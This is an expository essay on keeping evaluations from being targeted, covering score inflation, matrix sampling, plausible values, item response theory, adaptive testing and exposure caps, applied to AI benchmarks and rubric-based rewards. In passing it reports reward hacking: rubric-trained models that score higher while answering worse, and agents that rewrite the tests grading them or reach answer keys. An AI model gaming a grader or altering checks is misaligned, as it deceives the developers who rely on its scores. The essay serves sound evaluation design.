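# Rotating and sampling evaluation items so that optimized models cannot target a fixed test

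## How optimizing for a fixed test separates the score from the skill

Item sampling and item rotation are ways of building a test so that people who prepare for it cannot know exactly what it will contain. Both come from educational testing, where schools and teachers under pressure to raise scores have reason to teach what the test covers and neglect the rest. AI developers have a similar problem. They compare models by their scores on published sets of tasks, and they train models by rewarding answers that an automatic grader rates highly. Either way, a model can learn to score well without getting better at the skill the developers wanted to measure.

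### Tests, benchmarks and rewards

A driving theory test illustrates the basic terms. An item is one scored unit, such as a question about stopping distances. The domain is all the skill or behavior that the score should represent, here everything a safe driver has to know. The licensing agency keeps an item pool of perhaps several hundred questions, and each candidate gets a form, the forty questions that candidate has to answer.

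A test form is often tiny compared with its domain. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) imagines a magazine publisher who tests internship applicants on 40 words. A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to the version of the example in Education Week (2008), so the test omits more than 99 percent of the domain. The test can still work, because applicants who know more of the 40 words will mostly know more of the others too. But if somebody teaches every applicant the 40 words just before the test, scores rise and the publisher can no longer use them to tell who has the larger vocabulary, even though there is nothing wrong with the words and the applicants really do know them. This is called score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in mastery of the domain.

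In an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational measurement at Harvard, compared a test to a political poll. The comparison fits because a poll would fail in the same way if a campaign found out who was in the sample and canvassed only them.

In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers compare models. The model being trained is called the policy when viewed as a rule for choosing responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces several responses, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People cannot score every response by hand, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Another option is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria like the sheet a driving examiner uses to assess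 mirrors, signals and parking. Each criterion is called an item, and another model usually checks whether the response meets it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats human preferences, AI judgments and automatic checks as proxies for an objective that nobody can measure directly. The proxy reward is the easy-to-obtain signal that training uses. Researchers check it against a gold score, a better measure that they keep out of training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the same responses. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what its designers meant it to capture.

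### Test weights and inference weights

In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) proposed a way to judge whether a gain in scores is real. Koretz and Béguin (2010) summarize it in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*. They view a test as a collection of performance elements, a deliberately vague term for every aspect of performance that affects either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. Examples include solving a linear equation and reading a graph on which the line always happens to slope upward.

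Let the score ζ be any function of performance on the elements, ζ = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ). The effective test weight of element *i* is the partial derivative

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

that is, how far the score moves when performance on that element moves a little and everything else stays put. Each element also has an inference weight, its importance to the intended conclusion. Koretz and Béguin concede that inference weights are hard to formalize, since the people who use scores rarely spell out what they want to conclude. The comparison of the two weights is still the heart of the framework. Some elements matter and appear on the test. Many more matter and do not appear, even where a test touches every item in a state's curriculum standards, because each standard can take many different forms. And some elements affect the score although they have an inference weight of zero.

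Suppose that a domain consists of 100 equally important skills and that a fixed test covers 20 of them. Every skill has an inference weight of 1/100. The tested skills have test weights of 1/20, and the other 80 have test weights of zero. A teacher or a training process raises performance on each tested skill by 30 points and leaves the rest unchanged. The score rises by 20 × 1/20 × 30 = 30 points, while mastery of the domain rises by 20 × 1/100 × 30 = 6 points. The other 24 points are inflation, even though the gains on all 20 skills are real. Inflation can be larger than this, because the extra effort usually has to be taken from other work. If the 80 untested skills each fall by 7.5 points, mastery of the domain does not rise at all, but the score still rises by 30.

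Unlike the weights of a school test, those of a rubric can almost be looked up. The usual rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, so if the policy meets criterion *i* with probability pᵢ, raising pᵢ raises the expected reward at a constant rate, wᵢ/Σw, however hard or important the criterion is. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment that in effect measured test weights directly, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the shift of about one point that a harmless paraphrase produced. The recommendation's test weight was therefore close to zero, although it may be most of what matters to a patient.

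### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Reallocation means shifting effort from untested to tested parts of the domain. Koretz thinks it can be justified. If a ninth-grade test shows that pupils are weak at basic algebra, their teachers should spend more time on algebra, and whether this inflates scores depends on how important the material they drop is. He also insists that aligning a test with official standards does not prevent inflation, since a well-aligned test is still a small sample of the domain. Kentucky's test followed published standards, and its scores rose far more than the state's results on a national test of similar material.

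Coaching means preparing pupils for incidental features of the test. Koretz and Béguin cite a preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test that advised pupils to rely on the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples, because questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number answers. A pupil who does this can get the marks without understanding the theorem. A little coaching can be harmless or even useful, such as showing young children how to fill in the bubbles on their first answer sheet.

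Reallocation and coaching inflate scores in different ways. After reallocation, the test still measures each tested skill fairly, but the total score overstates improvement across the domain. Coaching makes the test overstate improvement in the tested skills themselves. In the example of 100 skills, suppose that 10 of the 30 points come from familiarity with the question format. The score still rises by 30 points, but the tested skills have improved by only 20 and the domain by 4. A test that varies its topics but keeps the same question templates would therefore discourage reallocation but have almost no effect on coaching.

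AI developers begin to reallocate effort toward a test when they decide where to spend money. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models a benchmark designer who publishes a weight for each item and a laboratory that then divides its effort among activities such as pretraining and fine-tuning. With quadratic costs, the laboratory's best choice is a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv, where A records how much each activity improves each item, C describes the costs and v is the vector of published weights. The formula does not include the weights that society would attach to the items. An item with no published weight improves only if an activity that helps a weighted item also helps it. The model also implies that when measurement is precise, the designer should set the published weights close to the social ones. A fixed test that covers 20 of 100 skills cannot do this,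 because the other 80 skills have a published weight of zero.

Training can also separate the score from the skill. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on medical rubrics raised a small model's score on rubric criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they did not. The trained model had gained mostly in completeness and lost in factual correctness, conciseness and relevance.

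Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause, though their explanations seem compatible. Mahmoud and colleagues point to rubrics that fail to mention important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the practice of adding up points across criteria. It recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. An element can have a test weight near zero because no criterion mentions it, or because the scoring formula lets easier points make up for it. Some omissions are also hard to repair by adding criteria of the usual kind. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes rubrics that score an AI tutor one move at a time, so monotony has no weight. In one part of the test, a corrected model offered every learner the same option, and its aggregate score went up.

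Practice with a test's format is the closest benchmark equivalent to coaching. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models from the benchmarks of 2022 to 2024. With equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. They had no such advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored by the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. When the researchers recast those same questions in the MMLU format, the newer models led by a roughly similar margin. Skill with multiple choice can explain this more easily than memorized questions can. Fine-tuning all the models on the same multiple-choice material removed the gap on MMLU. The researchers consider this preparation acceptable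 or at least unavoidable, much as many teachers view practice papers.

In training, coaching means that a model learns to give answers that benefit from the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and all three reference judges rejected it. In 36 percent, the grader had accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In about 35 percent, it had credited something the answer didn't state or support, and in the rest it had matched the answer to the criterion too loosely, often on topic alone. A stronger grader made about one-seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a subtler example, in which a model learns the language of uncertainty but its confidence remains as badly calibrated as before.

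Cheating gets the score without doing the task. In schools, it includes leaking papers and altering answer sheets. In AI, it includes training on the test questions and, for models that can operate a computer, rewriting the software tests that grade their work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compared scores with and without such shortcuts in five cases and found that the shortcuts inflated scores by 0.447 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect score. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, leaves cheating out of his analysis because it can arise under almost any measurement practice. That reasoning applies poorly to AI agents, because whether an agent can reach the answer key depends on how the designers built the test environment. In one of the five cases, removing access to the answers was enough to lower the score by 0.447.

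### Three measures, two kinds of pressure

Reallocation and coaching both require the test's content, format, style or scoring to be predictable. Sampling makes the test less predictable by drawing each form from a pool with many more items than any one test taker will see. Secrecy keeps the items from people who would prepare for them. Rotation replaces the items in use, so what people learn from this year's test helps them less with next year's.

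How strong these measures need to be depends on whether the test is a benchmark or a reward. Developers optimize against a benchmark between releases by looking at the scores, changing the training data or the method, and trying again. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining data partly by running trials on benchmarks. This pressure passes through human decisions, and it may distort rankings less than scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that the ranking of image-recognition models on the ImageNet benchmark carried over well to other datasets, although the accuracy figures did not. Rankings stay the same if every model gains the same amount from preparation. With language models this is a risky assumption, because developers do not all prepare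 equally, and a weaker model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test."

Training optimizes against a reward at every step. Each medical run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, for a total of 153,600 scored responses. The method compares the 8 responses to each prompt with one another, so a grader that scored all of them too high by the same amount would do no harm. Training amplifies errors that favor some responses over others. Koretz observes that for teachers to inflate scores, they must notice what is predictable about a test and find a way to exploit it. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to notice the grader's errors for training to exploit them, because a response that scores well becomes more likely whether the reason for its score is good or bad.

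Secrecy protects a reward less than it protects a benchmark. A developer can keep a benchmark's items private and release only one overall score for each new model, but a reward has to score every response the model produces in training, and each score reveals some information about the criteria behind it.

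## Spreading a large item pool over many short tests

Most tests have to fit into an hour or two, so a single form leaves out much of its domain. *Matrix Sampling of Items in Large-Scale Assessments* (Childs and Jaciw, 2003) gives the hypothetical example of a state preparing a science test for fifth-graders. To cover the curriculum, its staff write 32 items that each need about ten minutes of written work and 16 multiple-choice items that take about two minutes each. The whole set would take almost six hours, but the schools will allow only two. The state could use a quarter of the items and drop the rest, but teachers might then decide that the missing topics matter less. It could instead use matrix sampling, dividing the items into four sets and giving each pupil one set at random. Each pupil would then work for about an hour and a half, and every item would still be answered by some of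 the pupils.

Spreading the pool over many forms keeps reallocation from inflating a school's average score. Suppose again that a domain consists of 100 equally important skills, and that the pool now covers all of them while each pupil's form covers 20. Across a large school, every skill has a test weight of 1/100 in the average score, the same as its inference weight. If teachers raise performance on 20 skills by 30 points and leave the other 80 alone, the school's average and its mastery of the domain both rise by 6 points, even if the teachers have a list of all 100 skills. A single pupil's score is easier to inflate, because a pupil who happened to get the 20 practiced skills would gain the full 30 points. Nobody should therefore be able to predict who gets which form.

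### From items to booklets

The best-known program of this kind is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what American students know and can do. It reports results for the country, the states and large groups of students, but not for individual students.

Test designers first group the items into blocks. A block can keep together items about the same reading passage, and blocks also help prevent forms that cover topics unevenly. *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, by Gonzalez and Rutkowski, gives the example of a pool of 1,000 multiple-choice mathematics items in five subdomains. Ten items drawn at random could all come from one or two subdomains. Making 200 blocks with one item from each subdomain ensures that every form covers all five. Gonzalez and Rutkowski suggest that each of the five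 answer letters could also be correct once in every block. They add that the designers shouldn't advertise this, since a pupil who knew the rule could find the last answer in a block by elimination.

The designers then combine the blocks into booklets, as NAEP called its paper forms. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs the survey, and NCES's *Example of a BIB Design* has five blocks, A to E, and ten booklets of two blocks each:

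| Booklet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | A | B | C | D | E | A | B | C | D | E |
| Second block | B | C | D | E | A | C | D | E | A | B |

Five blocks form ten pairs, and each pair gets one booklet. Booklets 1 to 5 pair each block with the next one in alphabetical order, with E followed by A, and booklets 6 to 10 pair each block with the one two letters later. Every block therefore appears in four booklets, twice in first place and twice in second. Statisticians call this a balanced incomplete block design. It is incomplete because each student answers only two-fifths of the pool. A tenth of the students take any given pair of blocks.

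Balancing the positions of the blocks matters because students tend to do worse on items near the end of a booklet, as the American Institutes for Research (AIR) notes in its account of the method. A block that always came last would therefore look harder than it is. Every pair of blocks also has some students in common, so analysts can calculate the correlation between any two blocks, which helps them put all the items on one scale.

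Finally, the survey has to assign the ten booklets to ten equivalent groups of students. Staff sort the booklets into a repeating sequence and hand them out in that order, a procedure called spiraling, so that students in the same session get different ones. Before 1984, everyone in a NAEP session took the same booklet. Because students at one school tend to resemble one another, thirty of them answering the same block provide less information than thirty students from different schools. With spiraling, each block reaches fewer students in any one school but more schools.

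Full balance requires many more booklets as the pool grows, because pairing each of *b* blocks with every other takes *b*(*b* − 1)/2 booklets. The eight blocks in NCES's *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design* would need 28. The design uses only 16 because it pairs each block with all the others in its own content area but with only one from the other area. TIMSS 2007, an international survey of mathematics and science, spread 215 eighth-grade mathematics items over 14 blocks and used each block in two booklets. Pairing all 14 with one another would have taken 91 booklets. Most NAEP assessments moved to computers in 2017, but NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design* describes the same approach, in which each student is tested in one subject and spends about an hour and a half in total.

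### The error of a group average

With a fixed number of answers to collect, a survey can learn more about a group by asking many people a few questions each. Lord (1961), in *Estimating Norms by Item Sampling*, compared two ways to estimate how a population of 1,000 people would score on a 70-item test: giving the whole test to 100 people, or giving 7 items to each of the 1,000. Both plans produce 7,000 answers, but when Lord tried them on real data, the second gave a slightly better estimate of the distribution of scores in most cases. The study became a journal article in 1962, and AIR credits it with showing that, for estimating the proportion of correct answers, testing many people on one item each gives a smaller standard error than testing fewer people on many items. Surveys ask each person many more items than that because recruiting another person costs far more than asking another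 question.

The reason becomes clear when the error is split into its sources. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education, writes the score of person *p* on item *i* as

X_pi = μ + ν_p + ν_i + ν_pi.

Here μ is the overall mean, ν_p is how much better or worse the person is than average, and ν_i is how much easier or harder the item is than average. The residual ν_pi is whatever remains, such as a lucky guess or a topic this person knows well. The three effects have variances σ²_p, σ²_i and σ²_pi.

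Suppose that a survey draws N people at random and gives each of them n items. Across the whole group it uses K different items, all equally often. The group mean then averages N person effects, K item effects and N × n residuals. If these are independent, their variances add up:

Var(group mean) = σ²_p/N + σ²_i/K + σ²_pi/(Nn).

When everybody takes the same form, K equals n. Matrix sampling makes K larger without asking anybody to answer more items.

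If the proportion of correct answers varies across items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the item variance is 0.04. With one shared form of 20 items, the item term is 0.04/20 = 0.002, and its square root, the standard error from the choice of items, is 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. If the survey instead spreads a pool of 200 items over the group, the item term is 0.04/200 = 0.0002 and the standard error is 1.4 points, although each person still answers 20 items.

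The other two terms are usually much smaller. In 1996, NAEP tested about 2,000 students per state in each grade, according to the National Research Council's *Streamlining the Design of NAEP* (1999). Suppose the person variance is 0.03 and the residual variance is 0.17, which are reasonable figures for right-or-wrong items with an average of 60 percent. For 2,000 students with 20 items each, the person term is 0.000015 and the residual term is about 0.000004. The total standard error is then 4.5 points with the shared form and 1.5 with the pool. Doubling the number of students would barely reduce the shared form's error, because the item term doesn't depend on the number of students. A real survey has a larger person term because it samples students in clusters by school.

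The item term matters less if the aim is only to compare two groups. When both take the same form, a hard set of items lowers both averages, and most of the effect cancels out of the difference. A shared form therefore works well for rankings, provided neither group has prepared for those particular items. If one school has practiced the form, its average is biased upward, and no term in the formula covers that bias. A larger sample would make the estimate of the inflated average more precise without reducing the bias.

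### What individual students lose

The design that gives this precision also makes each student's own score rough. With the same variances, a score on 20 randomly drawn items has an error variance of (0.04 + 0.17)/20 = 0.0105, or a standard error of about 10 points. The students' true scores have a standard deviation of only 17 points, so the test can tell a strong student from a weak one but not much more. If a student answered all 200 items, the standard error would be about 3 points. NCES accepts this loss, and its *Estimation of Population and Student Group Distributions* states that NAEP does not give students enough items for reliable individual scores.

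Scores from different forms are also hard to compare, because one pupil may have had easier items than another. Some states that needed individual results gave every pupil a set of common items and sampled the rest. Childs and Jaciw describe Kentucky's 1994/95 eighth-grade mathematics test, in which every pupil answered six common items and two of the other 24. Individual scores came from the common items, so they depended on a fixed test of only six items.

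Kentucky's test also shows the risk of using a small pool. The score inflation mentioned earlier occurred even though most of the mathematics items were matrix-sampled across forms. The whole pool was 30 items, a small sample of eighth-grade mathematics. Matrix sampling lets a group of students cover the whole pool, but it can't make the pool represent more of the domain.

Rough individual scores are a problem even when only group results are reported, because they leave a group's average about right but exaggerate how much its members differ. Von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy show this with a basketball example in *What are plausible values and why are they useful?* The students at one school make an average of 50 percent of their free throws in the long run, with a standard deviation of 10 points between students. In a simulated tryout, 20 of them take ten throws each. Because luck affects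 the results of so few throws, their observed percentages have a standard deviation of 17.6 points, while the true figure for these 20 students is 9.5.

An analyst can correct for luck by moving each result toward the school average. If a student makes *x* percent of ten throws, the best estimate of the long-run rate is about

50 + w(x − 50), with w = 100/(100 + 250) = 0.29.

The 100 is the variance between students, and the 250 is the variance that chance adds to a percentage based on ten throws. A student who makes six out of ten gets an estimate of 53 percent. These estimates are good guesses about individuals, but their standard deviation is only 5.0, which is now much too small. The method gives the same number to every student who made six of the ten throws, although their true rates differ.

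Plausible values restore the missing variation. For each student, the analyst works out how likely each possible long-run rate is, given the student's throws and school, and draws several values at random from that distribution. In the basketball example, two sets of draws had standard deviations of 10.1 and 10.0. NAEP does the same with test answers and background information, drawing twenty values per student, according to NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values*.

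Analysts calculate the statistic they want separately for each set of draws and then average the results. If there are M sets, the error variance is the average sampling variance plus (1 + 1/M) times the variance between sets. The second term reflects the uncertainty from testing each student on so few items. Averaging each student's draws before calculating the statistic would shrink the spread again.

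Plausible values make sense in a survey of schools, but using them as grades would be unfair because students with the same result could get different grades depending on their school. At a second school, where students make 70 percent of their throws on average, a student who makes six out of ten gets an estimate of 67 percent, 14 points more than a student at the first school with the same result.

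### When the test taker is a single model

NAEP's averages are precise because thousands of students each answer part of the pool. Testing one language model is like testing only one of those students. If a developer draws 20 items and gives them to one model, the score has the item error of a 20-item test, however large the pool was. The developer can't average over other test-takers, but can give the model more items, since it doesn't get tired.

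Asking the same questions repeatedly reduces the variance of a model's score only up to a point, because it does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates this variance from the variance in a model's answers to a given question. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the choice of questions contributes a variance of 1/12 and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. Two answers per question then reduce the total by a third, four reduce it by half, and an unlimited number would reduce it by two-thirds.

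Training is closer to a survey, because each update combines many responses. The medical runs described earlier used 512 responses per step. If they all shared a pool of 50 criteria and the grader checked each response against a random five, it would still check each criterion about 51 times per step. The update could reflect the whole pool, although each response's reward would be noisier.

When developers compare two models, they have to decide whether both should get the same items. Suppose that each model has an accuracy of 70 percent on 500 items. The variance of each score is 0.7 × 0.3/500 = 0.00042, which gives a standard error of 2.05 points. If the models take separate random forms, the variances add, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of √0.00084, or 2.9 points. If they take the same form, the variance of the difference is

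Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Models tend to miss the same items, so the covariance between their item scores is usually positive. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.05 points. Separate forms would need 1,000 items per model to match that. In general, separate forms need 1/(1 − ρ) times as many items as a shared form, where ρ is the correlation.

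A correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores on the same questions is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, the difference between two models' scores on shared questions has about the same variance as one model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, this implies a correlation of about 0.5.

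Separate forms need even more items, relative to shared ones, when developers average several answers per question. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of the difference between two models' scores at about 6 points for separate questions and 4 for shared ones, with one answer each. With averaging, the figures fall to 4 points and 1 to 2 points. Averaging removes the random variation in the answers, so most of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of the questions, which largely cancels if both models face the same ones. Separate forms would need between 4 and 16 times as many items to match the precision of shared ones.

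For benchmarks, this is a strong argument against giving each model its own random form. Developers can instead draw a new form for each round of testing and give it to every model in that round. The items are still unpredictable beforehand, and comparisons within the round stay precise, but comparisons between rounds have additional error from linking the two forms.

Many published comparisons have little precision to lose. If two models score about 70 percent and their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, a one-point lead needs about 8,000 shared items to reach the usual 95 percent threshold, or about 16,000 items per model on separate forms. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of nine models on the MMLU knowledge test. After correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not statistically significant.

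Reported error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small, which would make the real ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. This can happen because questions come in groups. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller took the grouping into account, the standard error on DROP tripled. A developer who samples from such a pool should therefore count passages as well as questions.

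### Item response theory and adaptive tests

If test takers do get different items, their percentages of correct answers are not directly comparable. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test takers on the same scale. The National Research Council calls it the "glue" that holds NAEP's different forms together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

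P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The test taker's ability is θ. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of success is 50 percent, and its discrimination, a, is how steeply that chance rises around b. Suppose a test taker has an ability of 1 and every item has a discrimination of 1. The test taker will get about 50 percent right on a form whose items all have a difficulty of 1, and about 88 percent right on a form whose items all have a difficulty of −1. An analyst who knows the difficulties would estimate an ability of about 1 from either score.

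To find a and b, analysts fit the formula to the answers of many earlier test takers. They then hold these values fixed and look for the ability that best explains a new test taker's answers. The method assumes that success depends only on ability and the item's properties. Preparation breaks this assumption. If a model has trained on a hard item and gets it right, the formula attributes the success to ability alone, and the ability estimate rises more if the item has high discrimination.

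The formula also shows which items are worth asking. The information that an item provides about ability is

I = a²P(1 − P),

and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 2, an item that the test taker has an even chance of solving provides 1 unit of information. If the chance is 95 percent, the item provides only 0.19 units, so it takes about five such items to replace one that is well matched. An adaptive test uses this to choose each item in the light of the previous answers.

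Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied the method to AI benchmarks. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks from the published results of 102 language models. To test a new model, their procedure, Fluid Benchmarking, estimates the model's ability, gives it the unused item that is most informative at that level, and updates the estimate from its answer. It repeats the last two steps until the model has answered a set number of items.

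Hofmann and colleagues tried the procedure on six models, each at 61 to 94 stages of training. One measure was how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same kind of skill. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual rank, so lower is better.

| Items per benchmark | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
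| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptive items predicted ranks slightly better than 500 random items scored by percentage. On MMLU, the adaptive method gave better predictions and steadier results with one-fiftieth of the items. Much of the gain in prediction came from scoring by estimated ability, and with 500 items, random selection did almost as well as adaptive selection. The choice of items mattered more for stability. With 100 items, an index of how much scores jumped between successive stages of training was 19.8 for random items scored by percentage, 17.8 for random items scored by estimated ability, and 6.1 for adaptive items scored by estimated ability.

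Part of the advantage comes from avoiding bad questions. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set, because a wrong answer key usually gives an item low discrimination. The procedure can also stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. In one training run, this took about 20 items at the start and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed number would have been too large at some stages or too small at others.

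The savings depend on having suitable earlier results. If none of the 102 models solved an item, their results can't show whether it is slightly or vastly harder than the rest, so all such items get the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all 102 will quickly reach these items, where its score means little. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item estimates regularly. At the current pace of improvement, that could mean recalibrating for every generation of models.

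In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to six safety benchmarks. They counted a reduced test as successful if its ranking of ten models left out of the calibration correlated above 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. Wherever adaptive testing met this standard, it needed at least 80 percent fewer responses than the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, it needed 99.9 percent fewer, or only a handful. The ability estimates also separated models whose ordinary scores were similar. On one set of hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95 percent of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Differences at that end of the scale depend on a few failures per model, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

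Spagliardi and colleagues also selected fixed subsets that developers can reuse for every model, with savings of 80 to 99.8 percent. These subsets are very useful for quick checks, but as protection against targeting they are close to the opposite of matrix sampling. A few items can stand in for thousands because models that do well on them also do well on the others, as with the 40-word vocabulary test. That correlation was observed in models that had not trained on the subset, and it may not hold once developers select models by their results on it.

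Adaptive selection offers some protection because the items change as a model improves, but it offers less than the size of the pool suggests. Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same item and then chooses each new item based only on the answers so far, so two models that answer alike get the same test. It also favors items with high discrimination, so a developer who tests many similar models will use those items repeatedly and leave much of the pool unused.

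## Keeping items secret and limiting how often they are seen

A large pool makes a test hard to target only while most of its items are unfamiliar to test takers. Pupils who have the items can memorize the answers without learning the skills, which they couldn't do with only a list of the skills in the pool. Testing programs that reuse items therefore keep them secret, limit how many people see each one, and look for signs that an item has leaked.

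### Running a secure pool

Specialists write each item, and reviewers check it for errors, ambiguity and bias. The program then pretests it on real test takers, often by including it unscored among the scored items. Their answers provide estimates of how difficult the item is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They can also reveal faults that the reviewers missed, such as a wrong option that the strongest candidates prefer. Items that pass go into storage that few employees can open. The program records how many people have seen each item and retires any that reaches a set number of exposures or seems to have leaked.

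Pretesting makes items expensive. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) put the average cost of a NAEP item at about $3,700 for writing and review and $36,500 for the pilot. Roughly half of new items fail the pilot, so each usable item costs about $80,000. Adding one more item would probably cost less, because the pilot figure seems to include a share of fixed costs such as planning and equipment. NAEP is also unusually expensive. Few other programs publish figures, but the National Academies concluded that writing, reviewing and piloting an item typically costs between a few hundred dollars and $3,000. At $3,000 each, a pool of 1,000 items would cost $3 million.

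Programs therefore reuse their items. A NAEP assessment has about 200 items and typically uses each of them in four rounds of testing, so it needs about 50 new ones per round. Reuse is fairly safe for NAEP because no student gets a score and nobody gains much by memorizing the questions. Those who run admissions tests have to assume that some candidates will try to memorize them.

### Capping exposure in adaptive tests

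Paper testing programs can limit item exposure by restricting how often they reuse a form and how soon a candidate can retake the test. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), a report from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), explains that adaptive tests need other methods because their item pools are expensive and testing can be continuous. Without exposure controls, an adaptive test also selects its most discriminating items repeatedly.

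The Sympson-Hetter method, which two researchers developed for the US military's adaptive enlistment test, limits how often each item appears. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* explains it with three probabilities. P(S) is the probability that the selection rule picks an item for a test taker. P(A) is the probability that the test taker actually gets it. P(A|S) is the probability that the software administers the item once the rule has picked it. They are related by

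P(A) = P(S) × P(A|S).

Suppose a testing program caps each item's exposure at 20 percent of test takers. Before the test goes live, the program simulates thousands of test takers to estimate P(S), the probability that the selection rule picks a given item. It then sets P(A|S), the probability that an item is administered once picked, to 1 if P(S) is 0.20 or less and to 0.20/P(S) otherwise. An item picked for 80 percent of test takers gets a P(A|S) of 0.25, because 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. Holding back popular items makes the rule pick others more often, which pushes some of them over the cap, so the program repeats the simulation with the new values until no item's exposure is much above 20 percent.

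During a real test, the software finds the most informative item and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no greater than the item's P(A|S), the test taker gets the item. Otherwise, the software sets the item aside for that test taker and tries the next most informative one.

The cap on exposure rates sets the minimum number of items the test must use. If every test taker sees 30 items, the exposure rates of all the items add up to 30, so a cap of 20 percent requires at least 30/0.20 = 150 items. With a pool of 1,000, the cap can't go below 3 percent, and a 3 percent cap would require using every item equally often. The Sympson-Hetter method limits how often popular items appear, but it doesn't by itself make the test use all items equally, because the selection rule may still never pick the least informative ones.

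The test loses some precision each time the software sets aside an item. With 30 well-matched items that have a discrimination of 2, the standard error is 1/√30, or 0.18. If the software replaces half of them with items that have a discrimination of 1.5 to stay under the cap, each replacement provides 0.56 units of information instead of 1, and the standard error rises to 0.21. The test would need about 12 more of the weaker items to restore the original precision.

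The loss can be smaller in practice. In simulations for *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations*, always choosing the most informative item gave a typical error of 0.204 in the ability estimate. A different method, which spreads use by grouping items by discrimination, raised the error only to 0.210. The tests could vary in length, so this method may also have needed extra questions. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* compared five methods and found a clear trade-off between exposure control and precision, with no method best on every measure.

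An overall cap can also allow heavy exposure among similar candidates. If every candidate in the top tenth sees a very hard item and nobody else does, its exposure rate is 10 percent, well within the cap. One of these candidates can then tell another most of what will be on the test.

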